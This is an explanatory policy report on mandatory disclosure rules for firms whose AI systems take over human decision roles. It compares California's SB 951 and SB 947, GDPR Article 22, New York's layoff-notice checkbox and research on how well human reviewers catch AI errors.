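# Mandatory disclosure when AI takes over human decision roles

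## Why require firms to report AI taking over human decisions

Firms and public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for work that used to need human judgment, such as approving insurance claims, screening job applicants or choosing employees to dismiss. A mandatory disclosure rule requires a firm to report this change to its workers, the person whose claim or application the system decided, a government department, or the public. Several American states have passed laws that come close to such a rule, but most deal with job losses or bias testing, and few require a record of who makes the decision.

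Such a record would have to track decision roles. A decision role is a task in which a person has the authority to choose between outcomes that matter to others, whether or not the task fills a whole job. A claims examiner has one, deciding whether to pay or refuse claims, alongside a good deal of letter-writing and telephoning. A shop manager has several, including hiring, setting the rota and giving warnings. A typist may have none. Substitution has taken place in a decision role when an AI system, and no longer a person, settles the outcomes in practice, even if a person still signs the decisions.

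### Jobs and decision roles

Two invented insurers show how far jobs and decision roles can come apart.

Alder employs 60 people to type handwritten claim forms into a database. It buys a system that reads handwriting and lays off all 60. Alder has not handed any decisions to AI, because its examiners still read every claim and decide whether to pay it.

Birch's 40 examiners each decide about 20 claims per working day, or 800 in total. The company installs a system that pays or refuses every claim under $5,000, which is nine in ten claims. The system now decides 720 claims a day, or about 180,000 a year. Nobody at Birch loses a job, and the examiners keep their titles and salaries and spend the freed hours on large claims and phone calls.

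California has since put both halves of this difference into law, in separate statutes that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The half about jobs is SB 951, which amends the state's law on mass layoffs. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), requires an employer whose mass layoff results wholly or substantially from AI or other automation to say so in the advance notice it already has to give. The notice must also list the "job functions" that the technology will take over, so an employer that laid off 60 examiners would have to describe what they did. Alder would therefore have to file, while Birch would not, because it has laid off no one.

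SB 947, the decision half, covers any automated system that serves "to assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). This is close to the idea of a decision role, but it doesn't separate helping a person from replacing one. The notice duty is much narrower than this definition, because an employer owes a notice only when it has relied primarily on such a system to discipline or dismiss one of its own employees. Birch's policyholders are not employees, so the 180,000 claims would produce no report under this law either.

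### What a report is for

The oldest purpose of a reporting duty in this area is to give workers time. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to announce a plant closing or mass layoff 60 days ahead. According to the federal rule, eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), this notice gives workers and their families "some transition time" to adjust, look for other work or retrain. A report with this purpose has to come early, before the firm knows how well its new system will perform, and it can be rough. Someone choosing a retraining course needs to know which work is going away and when, but doesn't need the system's error rate. Birch's examiners could use such a warning too. They still draw a salary, but their employer no longer pays anyone for the skill of judging small claims, and layoff law doesn't cover people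 in that position.

Advance notice to the workforce does not help a claimant whose accident happens after the notice is sent. To contest a decision, a person has to know that a system made it, what information the system used, and which human has the power to change it. Anyone whose claim or job a system decides therefore needs an individual report, delivered with the decision. SB 947 partly meets this need. An employer that relied primarily on a system to dismiss someone must tell the employee so and name a human contact. The employee may also ask for a description of the personal data behind the output, but the statute creates no right of appeal.

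SB 947 also requires less human judgment than its publicity suggested. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summed up the law as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone, but the statute forbids relying *solely* on a system. If an employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the output using personnel files, evaluations, witness interviews or similar material. The notice must state that a human did so, but that statement would not show how long the reviewer spent on the file.

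Third, legislators and the public can use the reports to learn how much human judgment firms are replacing across an industry or a country. This requires comparable figures, so every firm has to use the same definitions and cover the same period. Firms with nothing to declare have to say so, because a blank could mean either no change or no answer. Firms also need a shared definition of a single decision. One lender might log a mortgage as one decision and another as five, with separate entries for identity, income, valuation, price and final approval.

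Existing job counts suggest what happens without common definitions. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported a tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas in which employers cited AI for 142,393 American job cuts in 2026 up to the end of November. Giella also reported that no employer had cited AI in a New York layoff notice, although the form asks about it. The figures cover different areas and come from different kinds of statement, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But a legislator could use them to support widely different claims, and neither measures how many decisions AI has taken over from people.

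Comparable figures would also be relevant to a larger worry, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Each handover may be sensible on its own, and a firm could reverse it. But after enough handovers, people might no longer be able to steer or reverse the important decisions that AI systems make, even though no single event marked the loss of human control.

These purposes are hard to serve with one form because their requirements conflict. A notice filed two months before a system starts work cannot include the override rate (the share of the system's proposed decisions that a human reviewer changes), because no decisions have been reviewed yet. A letter to a claimant is full of personal details that do not belong in a public register, and a register of annual totals contains nothing about an individual claim. The WARN notice can serve two kinds of reader with different reasons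 for wanting it because both need the same few facts at the same time. States and localities, for example, receive it so that they can provide services to laid-off workers and prepare for changes in the local labour market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reach a similar view from the law of algorithmic transparency. They argue that the people subject to a decision system, the general public and the firm's competitors each use information differently and should receive different parts of it. This reasoning also applies to disclosing who makes decisions, but their subject is how well a system decides. The disclosure they would require first is an error profile, which sets out how often the system wrongly refuses and wrongly accepts,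 and whether those errors fall evenly across social groups. Birch could publish an admirable error profile without telling readers that its examiners had stopped deciding small claims.

Choosing the wrong audience for disclosure can cause long delays. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil 2007) recounts that the earliest American factory safety laws, from the late nineteenth century, required employers to record and disclose injury rates. The records went to the government. Workers had to wait until 1983 for a rule from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, that required employers to tell them about the dangerous chemicals they handled.

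### The working parts of a reporting duty

Any reporting rule has to specify seven things: the event or condition that obliges a firm to report (the trigger), who must report, what the report contains, when it is due, who receives it, who checks it, and the penalty for failing to file or filing falsely. The federal WARN rule is organized in much the same way. Its section headings in the edition from GPO (2011), the US government's printer, include "Who must give notice?", "When must notice be given?" and "What must the notice contain?"

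*Full Disclosure* gives a slightly different list of five features, drawn from rules such as food labelling and company accounts: a specific purpose, specified disclosers, a defined scope of information, a defined structure and vehicle, and enforcement. It does not list the trigger separately. Food labelling doesn't need one, because shoppers can see whether a tin has a label. When software takes over a decision role, outsiders may see no change, so the choice of trigger determines whether they hear of it.

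The two California laws fill in the parts as follows.

| Part | SB 951 (layoffs) | SB 947 (discipline and dismissal) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A mass layoff (50 or more employees within 30 days), relocation or closure due wholly or substantially to AI or other automation | A decision to discipline or dismiss an employee that relied primarily on an automated system |
| Who must report | Employers, for sites with 75 or more people | Public and private employers, with exceptions for some union agreements and federal work |
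| Content | Number, occupation and location of the layoffs; job functions the technology will take over; type of system | Primary reliance on a system; human corroboration; a human contact; the employee's rights |
| Timing | 60 days before the layoff | When the employer announces the decision to the employee |
| Recipient | Affected employees, the state employment department, local officials | The employee |
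| Checking | No new procedure for testing the stated cause | The Labor Commissioner may investigate; once a claimant shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove limited reliance or compliance |
| Penalty | Up to $500 a day for failing to give notice | $500 per violation |

Both are event notices, which a firm files because something specific has happened or is about to happen. A periodic report is due at fixed intervals whether or not anything has changed. SB 951 is meant to provide some of the benefit of periodic reports by having the employment department publish quarterly totals from the notices it receives. But those totals cover only events that trigger a notice, so if every insurer in California did what Birch did, the industry's quarterly total would be zero.

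Legislators did consider a wider trigger. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) include a duty to notify the state when an employer stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, even if nobody lost a job. The final law replaced that duty with a study of hiring, due by January 2028. The wider trigger would still have been based on jobs rather than decisions, so Birch could have avoided reporting by continuing to recruit examiners.

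### How disclosure changes behaviour

A disclosure rule works through people's responses to the information, since the rule itself forbids nothing. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a cycle in which the law compels an organisation to release information, users act differently because of it, and the organisation notices and responds. Its simplest example is Los Angeles County, which in 1997 began to make restaurants show a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it, kitchens became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Sometimes organisations act merely because they expect a response. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures on their releases.

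The cycle stops if the user cannot act. Fung and colleagues found that labels on hazardous substances at work had little effect, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change conditions where they were. Most people subject to automated decisions are in a position closer to that of those workers than to that of the diners in Los Angeles. Job applicants can hardly choose employers by whether a person or an AI reads applications, and policyholders learn how an insurer handles claims only after paying the premiums. A notice helps them mainly if they have an appeal process, a lawyer or a union to help them act on it.

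Rules on reporting medical errors failed for reasons that also apply here. Telling an error from bad luck often took an expert investigation, and few people witnessed the event. Deciding whether a person or an AI settled an insurance claim also takes judgment, and the firm holds the evidence. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises policymakers to look for another tool when no agreed measure exists or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee disclosure. Both conditions are a greater risk for reports on human judgment than for reports on layoffs, which leave a payroll record. A government department that receives such reports has options that a claimant lacks, such as inspections and new legislation, but a firm has reason to change its conduct only if it believes that the department will read the report and might use those options.

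## Telling when AI has replaced a human decision-maker

A firm can report that AI has replaced a human decision-maker only if it can tell that this has happened, and most systems still involve a person somewhere in the process. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) separates fully automatic decisions, such as a spam filter's, from partly automatic ones, such as a bank employee's decision on a loan after an AI system has assessed the customer's credit. He warns that the employee may simply follow the computer because they lack time or skill, or want to take less of the blame. The loan decision would still count as partly automatic, even though the AI system had in effect made it.

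### Degrees of involvement

A five-step scale lets a firm describe the AI's role more precisely than those two categories do. The table applies it to small claims at Birch, the fictional insurer whose system handles every claim under $5,000.

| Involvement | What happens to a small claim | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| AI informs | The system gathers the policy, photographs and past claims, and an examiner decides | The examiner |
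| AI recommends | The system proposes payment or refusal, and nothing happens until an examiner chooses | The examiner, if the examiner studies the file |
| AI decides unless a person objects | The system's decision goes out after 24 hours unless an examiner stops it | The system, except where an examiner steps in |
| AI decides and people review samples | Decisions go out at once, and examiners later check 2 in every 100 | The system, apart from any sampled decisions that examiners correct |
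| AI decides alone | No examiner sees the claim unless the claimant complains | The system |

Substitution plausibly begins where the AI's decision stands unless a person objects, because a claim then gets an outcome even if nobody does anything. If an examiner falls ill under a system that only recommends, claims pile up and a manager notices, but under a system with a 24-hour window for objections, the refusals still go out on time. Checking samples afterwards changes little for most claimants. Birch's system handles about 180,000 claims a year, so a 2% sample covers about 3,600, and the system alone settles the other 176,400.

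The design of the process is only a starting presumption, though. Suppose Birch switched its system back to making recommendations and assigned two examiners to approve all 720 small claims a day. Each would have to review 360 files in eight hours, or one every 80 seconds, compared with one every 24 minutes when examiners handled 20 claims a day. A person would still formally decide every claim, but this would also be substitution because most claims would get only nominal review, meaning a human sign-off that rarely changes or tests what the AI system proposes. Conversely, an insurer with a 24-hour window has kept people in charge if its staff read every file and stop the bad decisions.

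A single system can also be on different steps for different outcomes. If Birch let it approve claims alone but had an examiner fully read every claim it proposed to refuse, the company would have handed over only the decision to pay. A form on which firms report only whether the claims department uses AI would not show this, so they would have to describe each type of outcome separately.

### "Solely" in European law

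The strictest of the legal tests is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people a right to avoid any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

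Article 22 also triggers disclosure. Other articles of the GDPR require a firm that makes such decisions to tell the people concerned that automated decision-making exists and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". These articles do not require the firm to report to anyone how many of these decisions it makes.

Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a firm cannot get around the word "solely" just by adding a human signature. The human oversight has to be meaningful, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Birch's two hurried examiners have both, but whether 80 seconds allows meaningful oversight is a question of fact that a data protection authority would have to investigate.

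In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a case in which the human decision-maker worked for a different company from the one that produced the score. A lender had turned down a woman after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this would leave her unable to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender did not have the information to give one.

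The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as the automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* highlights the judgment's statement that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU took this account of lenders' habits from the German court. The ruling therefore rests on how rarely people departed from the score, which is close to an override rate, but it sets no threshold. A lender that refuses 97 of every 100 low scorers presumably draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 70 might not.

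The holding also concerns a score that one organisation sends to another, so applying it to a bank that scores its own applicants requires further argument. The case shows that the supplier of a system may be the only party able to explain how it reaches its outputs, so a reporting duty that binds only the user may produce an uninformative report.

The text of Article 22 could still change. In a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission has proposed turning the right into a list of conditions under which firms may make automated decisions, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop this restructuring. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*,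 2026), but negotiations on the final law were still to come (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### "Substantially" and "primarily" in American rules

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that description only if the employer relies solely on its score, ranking or similar output, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. A tool's recommendation can therefore influence a decision without bringing the tool under the law.

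The weighting test has odd results. The definition covers an employer that gives an AI score 34% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 33% each, but not one that weights an AI score and an interview equally at 50%.

Formal weights can also misstate how much an AI score affects a decision. An employer might give the AI score 40% and the manager's interview mark 60%, both out of ten. If the AI scores run from 1 to 10 but managers give everyone a 7 or an 8, the interview can change an applicant's total by at most 0.6 points, while the AI score can change it by 3.6. An applicant with an 8 from the manager and a 5 from the AI gets 6.8 and ranks below one with two 7s, who gets 7.0. The AI score largely determines the ranking, yet the tool falls outside the weighting test because the interview has the larger official weight.

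The California Privacy Protection Agency's test depends instead on the human reviewer. Its rules cover technology that processes personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", and define substantial replacement as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part.

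This is the only one of the American tests that specifies both what a reviewer must be able to do and what the reviewer must do in practice. Birch's two examiners would probably fail it, since 80 seconds is little time to analyse a file. But a reviewer who studies every case and always agrees with the AI would pass, and a firm can claim that a hurried reviewer studies every case. The rules also apply only to listed subjects, such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, so they would not cover Birch's decisions on storm damage however it staffed the review.

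SB 947, the California law on discipline and dismissal, forbids an employer to "rely solely" on an automated system. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must corroborate the output and give notice, but the law does not define "primarily". None of its provisions apply before 1 July 2027.

A manager may be able to corroborate an AI system's output by checking only the data behind it. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's summary for employers, lists evaluations, personnel files, work product and interviews as material a manager will need to review. The statute, in the text CalMatters publishes, allows the manager to use either that kind of material or the data that produced the output. For example, a warehouse system might propose dismissing a packer for averaging 70 parcels an hour against a target of 90. A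 manager who finds the same average in the same scanner log may well have corroborated the decision. If the packer's scanner had been broken for two days, the manager would learn this only by looking further. The manager would then have to conclude that the output was misleading, and the employer could not use it.

Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters also reproduces, were stricter. One required a notice whenever an employer used a system "to assist in making" the decision, which would have covered AI that only makes recommendations. Another required the human reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". The drafts also protected independent contractors, including those whose accounts a platform deactivates, while the final law protects only employees. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the California Federation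 of Labor Unions sponsored the bill and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

| Test | Key wording | Applies from | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | 25 May 2018 | Decisions in which a competent person had real power to intervene, however seldom that person used it |
| SCHUFA ruling | Another organisation "draws strongly" on a score | Ruling of 7 December 2023 | Scores that lenders often depart from, and perhaps scores that a firm produces for itself |
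| New York City rules | "substantially assist or replace" | Enforcement from 5 July 2023 | Outputs with no more formal weight than some other criterion |
| California privacy rules | "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | 1 January 2027 for existing uses | Reviewers who analyse every output and always agree |
| SB 947 | "rely solely"; "primarily relies" | 1 July 2027 | Outputs that the employer treats as secondary; corroboration from the system's own data |

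With the same software and staff, an employer could be covered by the definition in one row but not by the definition in the next. A reporting duty that used any of this wording would also need evidence of what reviewers do with the outputs they see, which a job description or weighting formula does not provide.

### How well reviewers catch errors

Researchers usually test reviewers by deliberately giving them wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. A random half saw sound recommendations, and the rest saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the first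 group and 73.3% in the second. Because the second average includes three cases with sound advice, accuracy on the three cases with errors probably fell by closer to 23 percentage points than 12.

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In a set of 40 mammograms, 12 suggestions were wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

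Hiring shows a similar pattern, though the fault there was bias rather than any single wrong answer. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with résumés of matched quality. Participants picked applicants of different races at equal rates when they worked alone or with a neutral simulated AI system. When the system favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. An employer whose staff followed a biased system this way could still truthfully state that a human chose every applicant.

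The way a firm sets up the review matters too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) ran an image-labelling experiment with 2,784 participants and found that people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Many workplaces similarly let reviewers agree with one click but require them to write a justification if they disagree.

The best evidence that human reviewers can catch a tool's errors comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which studied a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the screening tool to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had information from the call, whereas the tool used county records. This suggests that a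 reviewer needs an independent source of information as well as time. That is a reason to worry about SB 947, which allows an output to be corroborated with the data used to produce it.

None of these studies followed a reviewer through months of routine approvals, and reviewers may catch more errors in a laboratory than they would at work. The two medical experiments put errors in 30% and 50% of the cases, whereas a decent claims system might err in 1% or 2%, and people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same holds for reading files, reviewers will miss a larger share of an AI system's errors as the system becomes more accurate.

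### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate, the share of AI decisions that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect on human review, but it doesn't show how many errors the reviewers missed. Two hypothetical lenders, Cedar and Elm, each made 1,000 decisions with an AI system, and reviewers at each changed 10, so both reported an override rate of 1%. At Cedar, the system made 10 errors and the reviewers caught them all. At Elm, it made 50 and the reviewers caught 10, so 40 applicants received a wrong decision.

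Even this comparison overstates how useful the override rate is, because it assumes that every override was right. Reviewers can also change good decisions into bad ones, and a manager who feared looking idle could raise the rate by reversing a few cases at random. A rate of zero does not prove that review is nominal either, since the system may have made no mistakes that month. The override rate is informative only alongside a second measure that distinguishes a good system from an inattentive reviewer.

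To estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, a lender can insert cases with decisions it knows to be wrong, count how many the reviewers stop, and withdraw the rest before they reach anyone. If Elm planted 20 such cases and its reviewers stopped 4, it could estimate that they catch a fifth of all errors. Since they had caught 10 real errors, the estimated total of real errors would be 10 divided by 0.2, or 50, of which 40 got through.

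That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 20 planted cases. Catching 4 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%, at 95% confidence, so Elm's real errors could number anywhere from 23 to 175. Planting 200 cases would narrow that range to roughly 38 to 68, but reviewers who met 200 planted errors among 1,000 real decisions would soon become more alert, and the test would no longer measure their ordinary attention. A large firm can spread its planted cases over a year, but a small firm makes too few decisions to hide them in.

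The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A missing income figure in a loan file is easier to spot than a plausible file that the system has misjudged, and a firm that designs its own test has an incentive to plant the easy errors. Some decision roles also lack an agreed right answer. A lender eventually learns whether the borrowers it approved repaid their loans, but an employer seldom learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

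Review time is easier to record, because most software already logs when a reviewer opens and approves a file. It is most useful for detecting when no review happened. If a file takes three minutes to read and the typical approval comes after eight seconds, reviewers usually aren't reading the files. Short times can be reasonable for simple cases, though. Long times are much weaker evidence, since a reviewer can leave a file open over lunch, and reviewers who know they are being timed can wait before clicking.

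A third option is to have reviewers decide some cases before they see the AI system's proposal. If they often disagree with the system in those cases but almost always agree when they can see its proposal, that suggests they are deferring to it. This method avoids planting errors, but a person has to decide each of these cases in full, which is the labour the firm bought the system to save. A regulator could reasonably ask for the override rate and review times every year, and reserve planted errors or blind decisions for high-stakes roles with enough cases to make the results meaningful.

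### Twelve nurses in the Bronx

In July 2026 several outlets reported that Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, had replaced 12 nurses with AI. A letter of 28 May gave the nurses 45 days' notice, according to the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026), and the layoffs took effect on 12 July. The job losses are clear enough, but it is much less clear whether AI took over any decisions.

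The nurses worked in utilization review, which involves showing insurers that a patient's care is medically necessary. They read charts, reviewed insurers' refusals and argued for coverage, according to a statement by their union, NYSNA, *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026). One of them, Marilyn Shuler, told the Bronx Times that most cases were complex and did not "fit a template". She also told the Guardian about discussions of medication changes and discharge planning, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026).

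The doctor ordered the care and the insurer decided whether to pay for it. But according to the union, the nurses judged what evidence would support a claim and how to answer a refusal, and a patient could lose an approved operation because of a weak submission. That makes their work at least partly a decision role.

Joe Solmonese, a senior vice-president at the hospital, called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading", and a spokesperson described Datavant's software as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". The Real News Network's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* (2026) reports that the spokesperson did not address whether the program uses AI, and notes that Datavant calls itself an AI platform on its website. The nurses had used the tool for some months before they lost their jobs. Another nurse, Ajita Mathew, told the Bronx Times that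 management had said Datavant was not AI. Mathew understood that "someone" would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart and send them to the insurer, but could not tell whether that meant a nurse or a machine.

None of the legal tests governs this case, but it can still be compared with their wording. Article 22 is hard to apply because the software appears to prepare a file and an insurer then makes the decision. The SCHUFA ruling would help only if the software produced something like a score and insurers drew strongly on it, and no account of the tool mentions a score. New York City's definition also requires a score, ranking or similar output. SB 947 would apply to the decision to dismiss the nurses rather than to any decision based on the software's files, and nobody alleges that software made the dismissal decision, which was made by Montefiore's managers. The group is also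 too small for the hospital to owe a mass-layoff notice.

California's privacy rules come closest, because they depend on what the remaining person does. If selecting the evidence counts as a decision, the software has substantially replaced human decision-making when the person who now clicks through the chart cannot interpret the output or change it, but not when a nurse still reads the chart and chooses what to send. The union had asked for this safeguard when it called on Montefiore to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review".

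Another test comes from the nurses' contract, which requires the hospital to meet with the union if "artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing. The union has filed a grievance, saying no such meeting took place. Hughes (2026) reported in December, in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*, that hospital executives say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause may not apply. The German court foresaw this problem in the SCHUFA case, where the firm using an output could not explain how its supplier had produced it.

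A reporting duty could avoid that dispute by requiring employers to describe the work before the technology. Even without knowing how Datavant's software works, Montefiore can say what the 12 nurses used to judge, who or what makes those judgments now, and whether a nurse can still change the submission before it goes to the insurer.

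## Layoff notices that ask about AI

Montefiore did not have to tell New York State why it dismissed the 12 nurses, because the group was too small to require a WARN notice. Larger layoffs require one, and states have begun to add questions about AI to it. Adding questions takes less work than creating a new report, since employers already file the notices and states already publish them.

### How a WARN notice works

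An employer first checks whether it is large enough to be covered by the law, then counts the jobs it plans to cut at each site. If the number reaches the legal threshold, the employer writes a notice giving the site's address, a contact, the date of the first job losses, whether they are permanent, and how many people will go from each job title. It sends the notice to the workers or their union, the state labour department and local officials, then must wait 60 days, or 90 in New York, before starting the layoffs. Meanwhile, the state puts the notice on a public list, and local agencies offer help with retraining and finding work.

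| | Federal | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | 100 or more full-time employees | Private employers with 50 or more full-time employees in the state | Sites with 75 or more people, including part-timers |
| Layoffs covered | 50 or more full-time employees who make up a third of a site, or 500 | 25 or more full-time employees who make up a third of a site, or 250 | 50 or more employees within 30 days, whatever their share of the site |
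| Notice period | 60 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Who receives it | Unions, or the employees where there is no union; the state; the chief local elected official | Employees and unions; the state; the local workforce board; local elected officials; school districts; local emergency services | Employees; the state; the local workforce board; the chief elected official of each city and county |
| Question about AI | None | A checkbox, since March 2025 | Extra contents, from 2027 |

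In New York, a layoff must affect a third of the site to require notice, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. This excludes some sizeable cuts. A company could dismiss 90 people from across a Manhattan office of 300 without giving notice, because that is only 30% of the staff. The same cut in Los Angeles would require notice. New York counts only full-time staff towards its threshold, but once a layoff reaches it, part-timers are also entitled to notice under the 2023 regulations, which the law firm Jackson Lewis (2023) reproduces.

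Employers find these rules hard to apply. Before New York's act took effect, another law firm, Littler, noted that the act borrowed heavily from federal definitions that courts and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had criticised. In a 2003 review of the federal act, the GAO estimated that about a quarter of the mass layoffs and closures of 2001 met the act's thresholds, and that employers gave notice in about a third of those cases. By those estimates, employers gave legally required notice for about one in twelve of that year's mass layoffs and closures.

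The notices that do arrive are still useful for predicting job losses. Pawel Krolikowski and Kurt Lunsford, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, collected notices going back to 1990 for *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*. They found that when notices in a state covered more workers, unemployment claims there tended to rise and private employment to fall, mostly within a month or two. An incomplete count can work as a warning if the missing share stays fairly steady. An employer's answer about whether AI caused the layoffs is harder to check, because researchers can compare headcounts with unemployment claims but have no similar record of jobs lost to AI.

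### New York's checkbox

In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed that New York ask employers filing layoff notices whether AI contributed to the layoffs. Clark and Foreman, in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*, observed that her proposal gave no guidance on how employers should present the information or what the state would do with it. The Department of Labor added the question to its filing system that March. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and must then name the technology.

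The department changed its form without the legislature amending the WARN statute, though TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose* called the change a new law.

In nearly a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering almost 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as the reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. The average notice covered about 38 people. Employers filed between four and five notices each on average, so the number of independent answers is probably closer to 162 than to 750.

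National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported in May 2026 that there was still no notice attributing layoffs to AI or automation. Giella repeated the finding in December for the year since the change, but gave no new total of notices. The latest finding of zero based on a known number of notices therefore dates from early 2026 and gives little information about layoffs in the second half of the year.

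New York also publishes a reason for each notice, but it can be equally uninformative. Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026) shows two notices, posted on 30 November 2026 for office closures affecting 888 workers, with the reason listed as "Other". Nothing suggests that AI played a part in those closures, but a reader of the state's list could not rule it out.

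### Why the national count is so much higher

Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026 through the end of November, according to Challenger, Gray and Christmas. That was 21% of all the cuts the firm counted and about 2.6 times the 54,694 for the same months of 2025. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told Giella that the companies citing AI in November included insurers and consumer products makers as well as technology companies.

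Most of New York's 750 notices date from 2025, so Challenger's total for that year is a fairer comparison. It was 54,836, according to the California Assembly's privacy committee. New York has roughly 6% of American jobs, so its proportional share would be about 3,300 job cuts. That makes a count of zero look surprising, although the estimate is crude because many of the cuts were at technology companies, a large share of which are on the West Coast.

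Part of the gap comes from what each source counts. Challenger tracks announcements, and a company that announces 5,000 cuts may spread them over several years or achieve some by not replacing people who leave. A WARN notice covers jobs at a particular site that are due to end within months. If only 20 of the 5,000 cuts fell in New York, the company would owe no notice there, although all 5,000 could appear in Challenger's national count.

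Employers also make the two kinds of statement to different audiences. An announcement of job cuts is partly for investors, who may welcome the news that AI is reducing costs. A WARN notice goes to the people losing their jobs, their union and local officials. If the layoffs had more than one cause, the same executive could emphasise AI in the announcement and leave it out of the notice without saying anything literally false in either.

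### Why no employer ticked the box

AI may not have caused the New York layoffs. Employers gave ordinary reasons for them, including bankruptcy, relocation, the end of a contract and the sale of the business. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, cites New York's disclosure rule in arguing that companies are "AI-washing" layoffs of software engineers, or blaming AI for cuts that have other causes. A survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by the careers site Resume.org, which the Assembly committee quotes, gives his argument some support. In it, 59% admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". If many employers do this, Challenger's figure is too high.

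A second possibility is that employers knew AI had contributed to layoffs and did not disclose it. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified this risk two months before the question appeared on the form. Ticking the box invites bad publicity and perhaps a union dispute, while an outsider would struggle to prove that an employer should have ticked it.

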